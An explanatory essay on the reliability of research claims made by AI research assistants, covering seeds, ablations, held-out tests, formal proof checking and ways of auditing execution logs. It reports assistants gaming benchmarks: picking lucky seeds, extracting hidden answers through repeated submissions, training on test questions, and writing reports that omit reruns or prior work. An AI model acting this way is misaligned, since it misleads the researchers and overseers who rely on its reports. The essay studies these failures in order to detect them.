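# Reliability of research claims made with AI assistants: single runs, whole-system tests, filters and reproduction

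## What a research report claims and what could support it

An AI research assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that runs experiments and writes reports on them. Researchers usually call such a program an agent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model connected to tools and working in a loop. Agents have written complete papers since 2024, most of them in machine learning, where an experiment is a program that the assistant can start without help. These papers look much like those of human researchers. Whether a reader should believe them depends on what the assistant ran, how many times it ran it, and how closely the paper's claims follow from the results.

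A person gives an AI assistant a goal, a computer, some starting code and a budget. The assistant edits the code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. At the end, it writes up what it found. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a minimal version of this loop, called autoresearch, in 2026. According to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*, the assistant changes a training program for a small language model, trains for exactly five minutes, checks one score, and keeps the change only if the score improved. That comes to about a hundred experiments a night.

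In one larger experiment, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two commercial coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, work for two weeks on a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The assistants made about 10,000 attempts, and the best needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. In another, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a much looser task. They gave an assistant the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for processors and free use of the web, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference.

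A human analyst who hands in a report can answer questions about it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant's report often goes to people who never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet use the report to decide whether to fund a project or adopt a method. Even the person who ordered the work may not have looked at those files. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding assistants a short statement of scope, left them running, and within weeks had notes, drafts and proofs that they expect would take months to review. Scientific publishing is based on the assumption that authors have checked their work before anyone else sees it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this assumption fails once one person can produce more than that person can read.

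The software around the assistant usually keeps a log that can be used to check a report's claims. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, describe this *execution record* as a sequence of steps, each containing an action the assistant took, the result it got back, and any notes it wrote at the time. Outsiders often can't see this record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the records or settings needed to repeat a run.

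### One sentence, five claims

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to speed up the training of a small language model with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training ends when the model's error on a fixed collection of texts falls to a target value. The original program, the baseline, took 60 minutes to reach the target. The assistant replaces the learning-rate schedule, which governs how large a correction the program makes at each step, and narrows the range from which the program draws the model's random starting values. It runs the changed program once, and the model reaches the target in 57 minutes. The assistant reports that its new schedule "makes training 5% faster".

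A *run* is one execution of this kind, from start to finish, with one setting of everything that can vary. One thing that can vary is the *seed*, the number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the training texts. Using a new seed repeats the experiment with different random choices. The changed program, the trained model and the file of measurements are the run's *artifacts*. The *scope* of a claim is the range of data, models, sizes and tasks over which it holds. The assistant's sentence doesn't specify a scope, so a reader has to infer one, and could do so in at least five ways.

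The most modest reading is a claim of *existence*, that the changed program once reached the target in 57 minutes. To support it, the assistant needs only that run's execution record and matching artifacts. A sceptic can ask for a *reproduction*, which means getting the same result again from the same code and data. A reproduction with the same seed confirms that the program does what the report describes, but doesn't show how much of the three-minute improvement was luck.

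Most readers will infer a stronger claim, that the new program beats the old one on average. This is a claim of *comparison*, and it needs several runs of both programs, under different seeds and otherwise equal conditions. The gap between the averages must be clearly larger than the scatter from seed to seed. Suppose the original program takes from 57 to 63 minutes depending on the seed. Then a single 57-minute run of the new program is no evidence of improvement, because the old program sometimes finishes that fast too. Shi and colleagues examined eight records from the same training contest that Prime Intellect's assistants entered, and found that repeating one configuration changed the model's error more than most changes of configuration did. The contest's rules require a result to clear a statistical noise floor, to prevent "seed hacking", which means trying seeds until a lucky one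 turns up.

The assistant also wrote that its schedule made the difference, although it had changed the starting values as well. A claim about cause needs an *ablation*, which here means repeating the comparison with the schedule removed and everything else unchanged. If the new starting values give 57 minutes by themselves, the schedule did nothing. An *integrated test*, which passes or fails a whole system with all its parts working together, cannot show whether the schedule helped. The changed program may train a good model in under an hour even if one of its parts is useless or harmful. When Prime Intellect had its assistants remove components one at a time from their best programs, one thorough round, with some retuning, took about 20 steps off the record because several components had been slowing training down. By comparison, the final lead over the human baseline was 60 steps.

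Even a careful ablation shows a change's effect only in the setup where it was tested. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of 32 tasks in which assistants try to make existing software run faster, includes a code change that multiplied speed by 1.01 or by 6.4, depending on whether another change was present. Similarly, the claim "The schedule saves three minutes" might be true only when the new starting values are also used.

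Someone who wants to use the schedule will have different texts and software, and so will read the sentence as a claim of *generality*. Supporting that claim requires runs on data and in implementations that the assistant did not use while developing the method. For the data, the usual safeguard is a *held-out test*, on material that played no part in development. The texts that decide when training stops would not qualify if the assistant had tried forty schedules and kept whichever hit the target soonest on those texts, because they would have helped to choose the winner. A *replication* is stronger still, because it tests the claim afresh with new runs, new code, new data or new people. For example, a colleague might write the schedule into a different training program and measure again. Results can change a lot from one set-up to another. In *Accelerate Bench*, identical source code produced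 speedups from 0.29 (less than a third as fast) to 2.12 (about twice as fast), depending only on build and runtime settings.

The boldest reading is a claim of *scaling*, that the 5% gain will persist with larger models, datasets or computing budgets. Supporting it requires runs at several sizes, spread widely enough to show whether the gain holds, shrinks or vanishes. People who train large models care most about this reading, but it is also the most expensive to support, which makes it tempting to skip the experiments. Shi and colleagues describe a case from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. One task is to forecast performance at a large budget from smaller training runs, and one agent supplied the forecast without training models at different scales.

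These five claims rise in strength, but they do not form a strict ladder. The schedule could help at every size even though the assistant misunderstood why. It could also win on average over many datasets and lose on the one that matters to a particular reader. *Position* (2026), an essay on claims of record performance in machine learning, sets out the conventional rule by which researchers declare method A better than method B: they compare the mean errors over k datasets,

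s̄_A < s̄_B, where s̄_m = (1/k) Σ_d s_m(d),

and stop there. The inequality holds equally well when A is slightly better everywhere and when A is much better on one dataset and worse on all the rest. The essay's remedy is that evidence should grow in proportion to the scope of the claim, which is easy to agree with and, for an assistant that made one run, quite demanding.

Other researchers draw nearly the same boundaries. Shi and colleagues score an assistant's statements against its execution record, and they count a statement as within the evidence only if it adds no untried setting, general rule, cause or forecast. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is about the inner workings of neural networks, but its checklist of common overclaims includes inferring a cause from observation alone and generality from a single distribution of data.

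Hedging is therefore a poor way to fix a claim that goes beyond its evidence. "Our schedule may make training about 5% faster" sounds more careful than the original but has the same scope. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), which describes a system for generating papers from experiments, requires the system to narrow a claim's scope, not just soften its tone, when the evidence falls short. In the invented case, a single run can support this narrower claim: "in one run of a 100-million-parameter model, the program with both changes reached the target in 57 minutes; the original took 60."

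### Four faults

An *overclaim* is a statement that goes beyond what its evidence supports. Reports by AI assistants contain four kinds of overclaim, which need different checks.

The crudest false claim is an invented result, a number or detail that no run produced. The assistant in the example would be inventing a result if it wrote that the gain "held across three seeds" after running one. An otherwise accurate paper can also contain an invented detail. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist and examines one paper it generated. The paper's main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, but it also named the model of processor used, which the system had no way of knowing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list similar errors in a public benchmark of research agents: 400 reported passes through the training data where the logs recorded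 320, and ten reported seeds where the assistant ran nine. Because an assistant may compute a value and never save it, they label a number without a source "not found" rather than fabricated.

In misattribution, the number is real but comes from the wrong experiment. For example, the 57 minutes might have come from an earlier trial on shorter texts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced reported numbers back through the assistants' files and found many such cases. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. In others, a single seed's result appeared as the average over three, or a standard deviation as an error. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that some step had taken 1.57 seconds. Someone who searched the files for these values would find them and might wrongly accept the claims, so it is more useful to check a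 number's *provenance*, meaning which run it came from.

Selection is harder to see, because every reported fact can be correct. If the assistant had run the new program under twenty seeds, nineteen of which took about an hour, and reported only the twentieth, the 57 minutes would be real and belong to the right experiment, but the reader would not see the other nineteen results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in two open-source systems that write papers automatically. They took five candidate experiments with a clear order from best to worst, swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and checked which one each system picked for its paper. Both systems favoured high test scores even where the other results were weak. A test set used to choose the winner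 is no longer held out, so the winning score will tend to make the method look better than it is.

A true result can also be stated too broadly. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) defines a claim as overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it, for instance because the claim goes beyond the tested settings or treats an association as a cause. "Makes training 5% faster" meets this definition even if every figure behind it is right. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents overstate negative results too. The agents tried their ideas on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, got nothing, and presented the failures as substantive findings. Sometimes a paper simply omits the scope of its result. Luo and colleagues gave one system a dataset in which they had secretly flipped 30% of the labels, so that even a perfect method would score 70% on the full test. One of the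 system's papers reported 71%. The code showed that the system had used only part of the data, which the paper did not mention.

Human authors also overstate their findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in academic evaluations of AI (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stretch a finding about particular models into a claim about "AI" in general. Assistants trained on published papers may have learned to overstate from them, though nobody has shown this.

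None of the four faults requires an intention to deceive. During the training contest, Claude Code stated flatly, and wrongly, that Codex had never repeated its results under several seeds. It had missed the runs because it expected file names ending in "_s1" and Codex's ended in "_seed1234". Luo and colleagues likewise found no sign that their two systems deliberately chose flattering measures of performance; the selection came from how the systems were set up to score their own experiments. Other cases look less innocent. In Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), as Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs and disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Intent matters to whoever has to repair the assistant, but a reader who adopts the schedule and finds that training still takes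 an hour has the same problem either way.

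## Three views of what makes a reported result believable

People who work with AI research assistants disagree about how to guard against these faults because they disagree about what a reader should trust. On the *outcome view*, a good score on a held-out test is enough, regardless of who or what wrote the report. On the *record view*, a claim is believable only if the execution record supports it. On the *replication view*, a general claim needs repetition, variation and expert judgment from outside the project. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. The researchers below mostly defend a way of running or grading research, and several accept much of the other views. Still, the three views lead to different conclusions about the assistant that cut a training run from 60 minutes to 57.

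### The outcome view

In April 2026 Anthropic published the work that comes closest to this view. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine AI assistants an open problem: how to train a strong language model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They call the problem "outcome-gradable", because one number measures success. Let w be the weak teacher's score on a test, c the score that the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers, and s its score under the method that the assistants propose. The share of the gap that the method recovers is

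PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers. The assistants had no copy of the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a separate server and got back a score.

Under those conditions, the assistants' account of their method hardly matters. If the predictions agree with answers that the assistants never saw, something in the method works, even if the assistants explain it badly. Wen and colleagues' assistants beat the methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning, and the team doubts that research needs "taste" as something separate from results. The score determines which idea is better, and a plain idea may beat an elegant one. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and verifying the assistants' solutions than they would have needed to come up with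 them.

Under the outcome view, the researcher needs only a simple test of the learning-rate schedule. The researcher sets aside texts that nobody used in development, times both programs with software that the assistant can't edit, and adopts the new program if it wins. A sceptic may object that one run proves nothing, in which case the researcher can average the score over ten seeds. If the sceptic then objects that the test used only one size of model, the researcher can add two more. Many objections can become part of the test in this way, which is the most attractive feature of the outcome view. It also explains why Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in their field to move from proposing and executing ideas to "designing evals".

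The score does not explain the result. A timer can't separate the schedule's effect from that of the new starting values, but someone who holds the outcome view can adopt the program and ignore the question. The score also leaves out anything the test doesn't measure. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) observe in *Discovery Foundation Models* that a search cannot recover a property that its evaluator systematically ignores. For example, a test that measures only time would not show that the new program needs twice the memory.

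Wen and colleagues describe how a held-out score can become unreliable. They let the assistants submit predictions as often as they liked, and concede that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between methods. Some assistants tried many seeds, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next one. Others extracted hidden answers by changing the prediction for a single test example, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least certain about. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited quirks of the data did well even on a second test set that the researchers had deliberately made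 different from the training data.

Their remedy is to try the assistants' ideas on entirely new datasets. They add that someone still has to verify whether the ideas and results are sound, which goes beyond what the pure outcome view requires.

### Where one artifact is enough

Mathematics provides the best example of the outcome view. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a mathematical statement and its proof in complete formal detail. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, checks that the proof follows from basic logical axioms without gaps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement holds in every case it covers, so a single file can establish a general claim.

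The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates the difference between checking cases and proving a claim with the rule that two even numbers always add up to an even number. Trying a few pairs shows only a pattern. A mathematician can prove the rule by writing the two numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are any whole numbers, and noting that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This equation holds whatever a and b are, so a program that checks it has covered infinitely many additions.

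The Riemann hypothesis shows how much this can matter. The hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on a single line. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer in 2021 that trillions of zeros lie on the line. Infinitely many remained unchecked, and a single one off the line would have refuted the hypothesis.

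On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. No person has read it in full. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", though neither the messy code nor who wrote it affects whether the theorem is true.

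The kernel can check Claude's work independently because it is a very different kind of program. It applies fixed rules literally, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. For the Riemann proof, the communities used several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a false assumption hidden in a proof can be used to prove anything.

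An experiment has no such checker. The claim about the learning-rate schedule concerns how long certain programs take to learn from real texts, which can't be derived from axioms. The assistant has to run the program to find out, and each run is like one more zero that a computer has found on the line. Lean could confirm that 57 is less than 60, but not that the next run will take 57 minutes. It could also help with a neighbouring claim, such as that a rewritten routine returns the same output as the old one for every input, because that depends only on the text of the two programs.

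Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the claim that an author makes, the artifact that a tool checks, and the verdict that the tool returns. A good tool returns a reliable verdict on the artifact, but it does not ensure that the artifact matches the claim. A statistics package, for instance, gives correct estimates for the data and model it receives, which may differ from those in the report. Eigner and colleagues say that their checking tools do not cover empirical claims that need validation against data. Even in mathematics, certificates are often missing. When OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, only about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions.

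### A correct proof of which statement?

The gap between claim and artifact exists for proofs too. Lean's acceptance of a proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people meant. For example, Lean defines the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers as 0 by default, so something that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined can look well defined. Translating a problem into a formal statement also requires choices, as the version of the Navier-Stokes problem in Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* shows. The official problem states the equations for fluid flow for all times from zero onwards, so the translator has to decide what a rate of change means at time zero, when there is no earlier moment to compare with.

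People can get such choices wrong. In January 2026, members of the Lean community discussed a purported solution of the Navier-Stokes problem that relied on an existing formal statement (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). One of them, Tomas Skrivan, recalled that AI had generated most of the collection containing that statement. He thought the statement was wrong, in which case even a flawless proof of it would have proved something else.

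*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof. Two independent comparison tools later found that the theorem Alpöge proved was identical to Mathlib's definition. Because other people had written the statement in advance, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to fit the proof. A sealed test set protects an experiment in a similar way.

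A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. OpenAI published both when its system solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, by showing that a smooth fluid under a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the final theorem. They argue that the Lean check does not verify the written argument.

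They explain that such mismatches arise because an AI model translating a written proof into Lean keeps revising its version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process checks that the reasoning stays the same. In a small demonstration, they gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial and a faulty proof of it that used the wrong factorisation. The chatbot corrected the factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. Some of the checking therefore falls to people who understand the subject.

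So even in its best case, the outcome view vouches for a result and not for the explanation that comes with it.

### The record view

Shi and colleagues start from the fact that an AI assistant leaves a record of its whole execution, whereas a human researcher usually hands in a paper that shows the path that worked. Peer review and replication, they write, "were built for researchers who could hand in only their results". With the whole log, a reader can ask whether each claim follows from something the assistant did, even when nobody knows the right answer. A score doesn't help much with this, because an assistant that went hours without improvement may have been patiently ruling out dead ends or flailing, and the final number would be the same.

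Open-Endedness Bench follows the rule "semantics proposes, actions dispose", which means that an assistant's prose can propose a statement, but only evidence returned by an action can support or refute it. A program first converts the log into a standard format and marks which steps returned new evidence about the thing under study, rather than just working on files or submitting a final result. A language model then reads the log five steps at a time and writes notes that describe either actions, such as checking a stated expectation, or statements, such as a belief, a prediction or an assumption that the assistant relies on without testing it. Each note must quote the log, and the program discards any note whose quotation doesn't appear word for word in the step it came from.

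The language model also answers narrow questions, such as whether a given check tests a given statement. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. Ordinary code carries out the remaining steps. Every statement starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted only when a check returns a result. Most scores are simple fractions. They measure how often the assistant responded in a certain way when the situation called for it, for example by reading an experiment's result and drawing a conclusion from it.

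Shi and colleagues designed these steps to counter two kinds of cheating. First, an assistant might see a surprising result and then claim to have expected it. The quotation requirement exposes this, provided that the software around the assistant writes the log and the assistant can't alter it. Second, an assistant that knows the scoring rules might fill its notes with thoughtful hypotheses and never test them. It gets no credit for these hypotheses because credit requires an action.

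In the running example, the rule allows only the narrow claim about one run of the program with both changes, because no action tested the schedule by itself. The log would also show whether the result was a lucky pick from twenty seeds, which readers can't tell from the final score.

It is hard to see what could replace the record as support for a claim about what happened. But a claim can match the record perfectly and still be of little use. The record may support only a claim about one run, on particular texts, with one machine, and readers will want to know more than that. The record also has to be complete. Some models leave their reasoning out of it, and Shi and colleagues can't tell unwritten reasoning from reasoning that never took place. Their method missed one cheating run because the script that prepared the run's training data was missing from the record. They also scored only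 runs whose assistants knew nothing of the method, so they don't know how much an assistant trained to score well on it could raise its score.

### The replication view

An assistant can accurately describe a badly chosen experiment. Because of this worry, Kirgis and colleagues had each unpublished paper's authors grade the assistant's answer, a method they call *shadow evaluation*. The results were two clear rejections. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a plain-language companion essay by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), gives the reasons for the method. In much AI research, it says, success is "often not immediately clear or verifiable". Researchers have to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to start again. If the hard part is choosing what to measure, a score on a measure someone else chose does not test it.

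The experts' objections show what outside judgment can add. One assistant had to design a detector that warns when the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Under the record view, a reader would also catch this mistake, since the assistant drew a general rule from a handful of tests. The record would help less with the objections to the other paper, on the personas that language models take on. Its reviewer complained that the main traits looked hand-picked and that one of the measures might be circular. A log can show that the assistant picked those traits and used that measure, but someone has to know the field to see that these were poor choices.

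Kirgis and colleagues think it matters which outsiders judge the work. They reject the blind peer review of conferences as a measure of research ability, partly because it is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have turned down about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also easy, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Researchers with an unpublished paper, by contrast, have spent months on the same question, and the assistant can't look up their answer.

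The researchers partly followed their own advice about variation. To check whether the failures came from one particular set-up, they repeated one of the experiments with a different model and different software around it. The same kinds of failure appeared. But they studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress, and that they would like "adversarial collaborators" in future work. They and their co-authors describe shadow evaluations as complementary to automatic scoring and blind review.

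They also concede that improving the speed and efficiency of existing AI systems is a verifiable task on which progress has been rapid. So they accept a good score for the bare comparison between 57 and 60 minutes. The disagreement is over the general sentence. On the replication view, that sentence needs someone else to replicate it and tests on larger models. An expert should also ask whether the old schedule was tuned as much as the new one. If an afternoon's tuning would have brought the old program down to 57 minutes too, the new schedule has no special merit, even though every number in the report is right.

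Some mathematicians want a proof to provide understanding as well as be correct. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that proofs confer the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to that problem or to the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider paying.

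Someone who holds the outcome view can fairly answer that understanding is valuable but isn't needed for belief. That seems right for a proof, because the theorem already covers every case. In an experiment, though, knowing why the schedule saves time gives the researcher a reason to expect the saving in a larger model, or not to. Without that knowledge, the researcher can only try more cases. Wen and colleagues come close to agreeing. They expect that if assistants optimise only for outcomes, hard-to-verify ideas will eventually appear, and science would then be "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training the assistants to make their work legible.

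### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether people can build tests whose scores rise only when the result really improves. Proof checkers do this for mathematics once someone has chosen the right statement to prove. If experimenters could do the same, supporters of the record view would have to concede that reading logs is a laborious way to learn what a good test already shows, and is useful mainly for repairing assistants. If assistants keep finding ways around the tests, supporters of the outcome view would have to concede that a score means little until someone knows how the assistant got it. The experience of Wen and colleagues suggests that assistants may keep doing this, though their server answered unlimited submissions, which is about as permissive as a test can be.

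It also matters how often assistants' reports misdescribe their own runs. If this were rare, readers could usually trust the text and check the log only occasionally. If it were common, the outcome view could still support believing the reported number, but readers would have to disregard the text around it. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the research as well as use the product. The record view is also vulnerable, because if the worst errors come from work that never enters the log, a clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks.

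The choice among these views also depends partly on how much results vary when someone changes the seed, the software, the data or the size of the model. If most gains carry over, people who hold the replication view would have to accept that one well-documented comparison is enough for much engineering work, and that outside repetition mostly confirms what the first team found. If gains often vanish elsewhere, the other two views are harder to defend. A claim that the record fully supports would often be too narrow to act on, and a held-out test from one project would be weak evidence about other projects.

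Finally, the shadow evaluations don't settle whether outside experts judge better than a fixed rule. If experts disagree with one another as often as the conference committees did, one expert's verdict is noisy, and defenders of the replication view should want several verdicts before trusting any. If experts agree, and notice circular measures and hand-picked data that scores and logs don't reveal, then people who hold the other views need their judgment. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers that the assistants consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

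## How often AI assistants' reports of success match what happened

Published figures on how often AI assistants misdescribe their own work range from no misreported experiments in two finished papers to invented or invalid results in most of the cases inspected, and nobody has measured an overall rate. Much of the variation comes from what each team counted. For example, an assistant can misread an experiment in its notes and still submit an accurate report. It can also draw a conclusion that its numbers don't support, even if it reports them all accurately.

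### Verdicts on single experiments

Shi and colleagues scored 119 runs on 12 tasks, using existing logs from three benchmarks. Ninety-one of the runs come from PostTrainBench, where an assistant has ten hours on one processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Another 20 come from Chip-Bench, where the assistant improves a hardware design, and the other eight come from the nanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that Prime Intellect's assistants entered.

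To check an assistant's statements against its actions, Open-Endedness Bench sorts the actions by purpose. A *check* tests an expectation the assistant has stated, a *probe* gathers evidence before a change, a *commit* carries out the work, and a *revise* action alters earlier work after contrary evidence. A prediction and its test may be far apart in the log, so the method needs the narrow questions described earlier to link them.

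Suppose the assistant in the running example wrote that the new schedule should reach the target sooner, and then started its run. The run tests that prediction, and the 57-minute result supports it. If the assistant also wrote that the schedule would help models of any size, the code would find no action to link to that claim, so the claim would remain untested however confidently the assistant stated it.

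Assistants often drew no lasting conclusion from an experiment. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, the assistant launched 62 experiments, but for only 30 did it read the results and reach a verdict that it never withdrew. On PostTrainBench, 37% of 6,115 experiments ended in such a verdict, compared with 24% on Chip-Bench and 85% on the speedrun.

Shi and colleagues could check the verdicts for the speedrun and Chip-Bench because the benchmarks' own logs record how experiments turned out. They counted an improvement as real if the result beat the run's previous best.

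| What the assistant concluded | Speedrun: share that really improved | Chip-Bench: share that really improved |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No stated conclusion | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, about five out of six improvements the assistant claimed were not real. Its claims were still somewhat informative, because real improvements were far more common when it claimed one than when it didn't. On Chip-Bench, its claims were almost uninformative, because a result it called an improvement was no more likely to be one than a result it made no claim about.

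The mistakes also affected what the assistants did next. On the speedrun, they modified or extended 91% of the results they had read as improvements, and 194 of 324 such follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. An assistant that wrongly believes its learning-rate schedule helped will keep refining it, and its final report may describe a series of advances that mostly had no effect.

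These percentages may overstate the assistants' errors because the standard for a real improvement is strict. An assistant that wrote "improved" may have meant, correctly, that the result beat the baseline or the previous attempt. The percentages may also understate the errors, since a single logged result can beat the previous best by luck and count as real. The table covers only 460 experiments, 310 from the speedrun and 150 from Chip-Bench, and leaves out PostTrainBench, where most of the runs took place. The verdicts are also working notes, and a final report could omit the false wins, although the follow-up experiments suggest that the assistants often hadn't noticed them.

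PostTrainBench provides evidence that assistants also break the rules to get better scores. Shi and colleagues counted acts such as training on test questions, choosing a seed by its score, and reporting a score on part of the test as the score on the whole. They flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the benchmark's own auditors had found cheating. They also flagged 13 others, which is less of a concern because the auditors looked only for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models.

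How often assistants broke the rules depended heavily on the task, and also on the model. Shi and colleagues flagged 10 of 14 runs on one test, BFCL, and none of 15 on another, AIME. On the tasks where any assistant broke the rules, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 violations per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1. GLM-5.2 mostly broke the rules by writing training examples that covered test questions it had failed. The two GPT models committed few violations, mostly by repeating one recipe with new seeds and keeping the luckiest result. These differences are large enough that a rate from one model on one task is a poor guide to the rate for another model or task.

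### Write-ups that leave out the reruns

In a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, AI assistants' final reports were less accurate than their working notes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, which asks an assistant to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Post-training follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The two assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

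Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

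Fable 5 and Sol, the assistants mentioned earlier, knowingly submitted the best of many near-identical runs, but their write-ups gave a different impression. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups described the assistants' mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind those mechanisms.

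The problem with both write-ups was what the assistants left out. Owen and Bye don't claim that either contains a direct falsehood. A reader could check every sentence, find them all accurate, and still come away believing that the assistants had invented something useful. This is selective reporting on a larger scale, and a reader needs the full list of runs to detect it.

Newer models behaved similarly. The SDPO paper was probably in GPT-6 Astra's training data. The model got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for that name. Yet it never mentioned SDPO or said it had used existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

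All four models overstated what they had done, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company's training. But this was one task with one target method, so it can't show how often assistants do this in ordinary research. Owen and Bye leave open whether the reruns were deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, the researchers had to check every result themselves.

### Honest numbers, poor conclusions

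The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues give the strongest evidence that AI assistants can report their experiments faithfully. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two papers in the evaluations, one on personas and one on detecting changes in data. Expert graders rejected both, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 respectively. But when Kirgis and colleagues went through the raw model calls and all the code, they found no sign that the assistants had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive.

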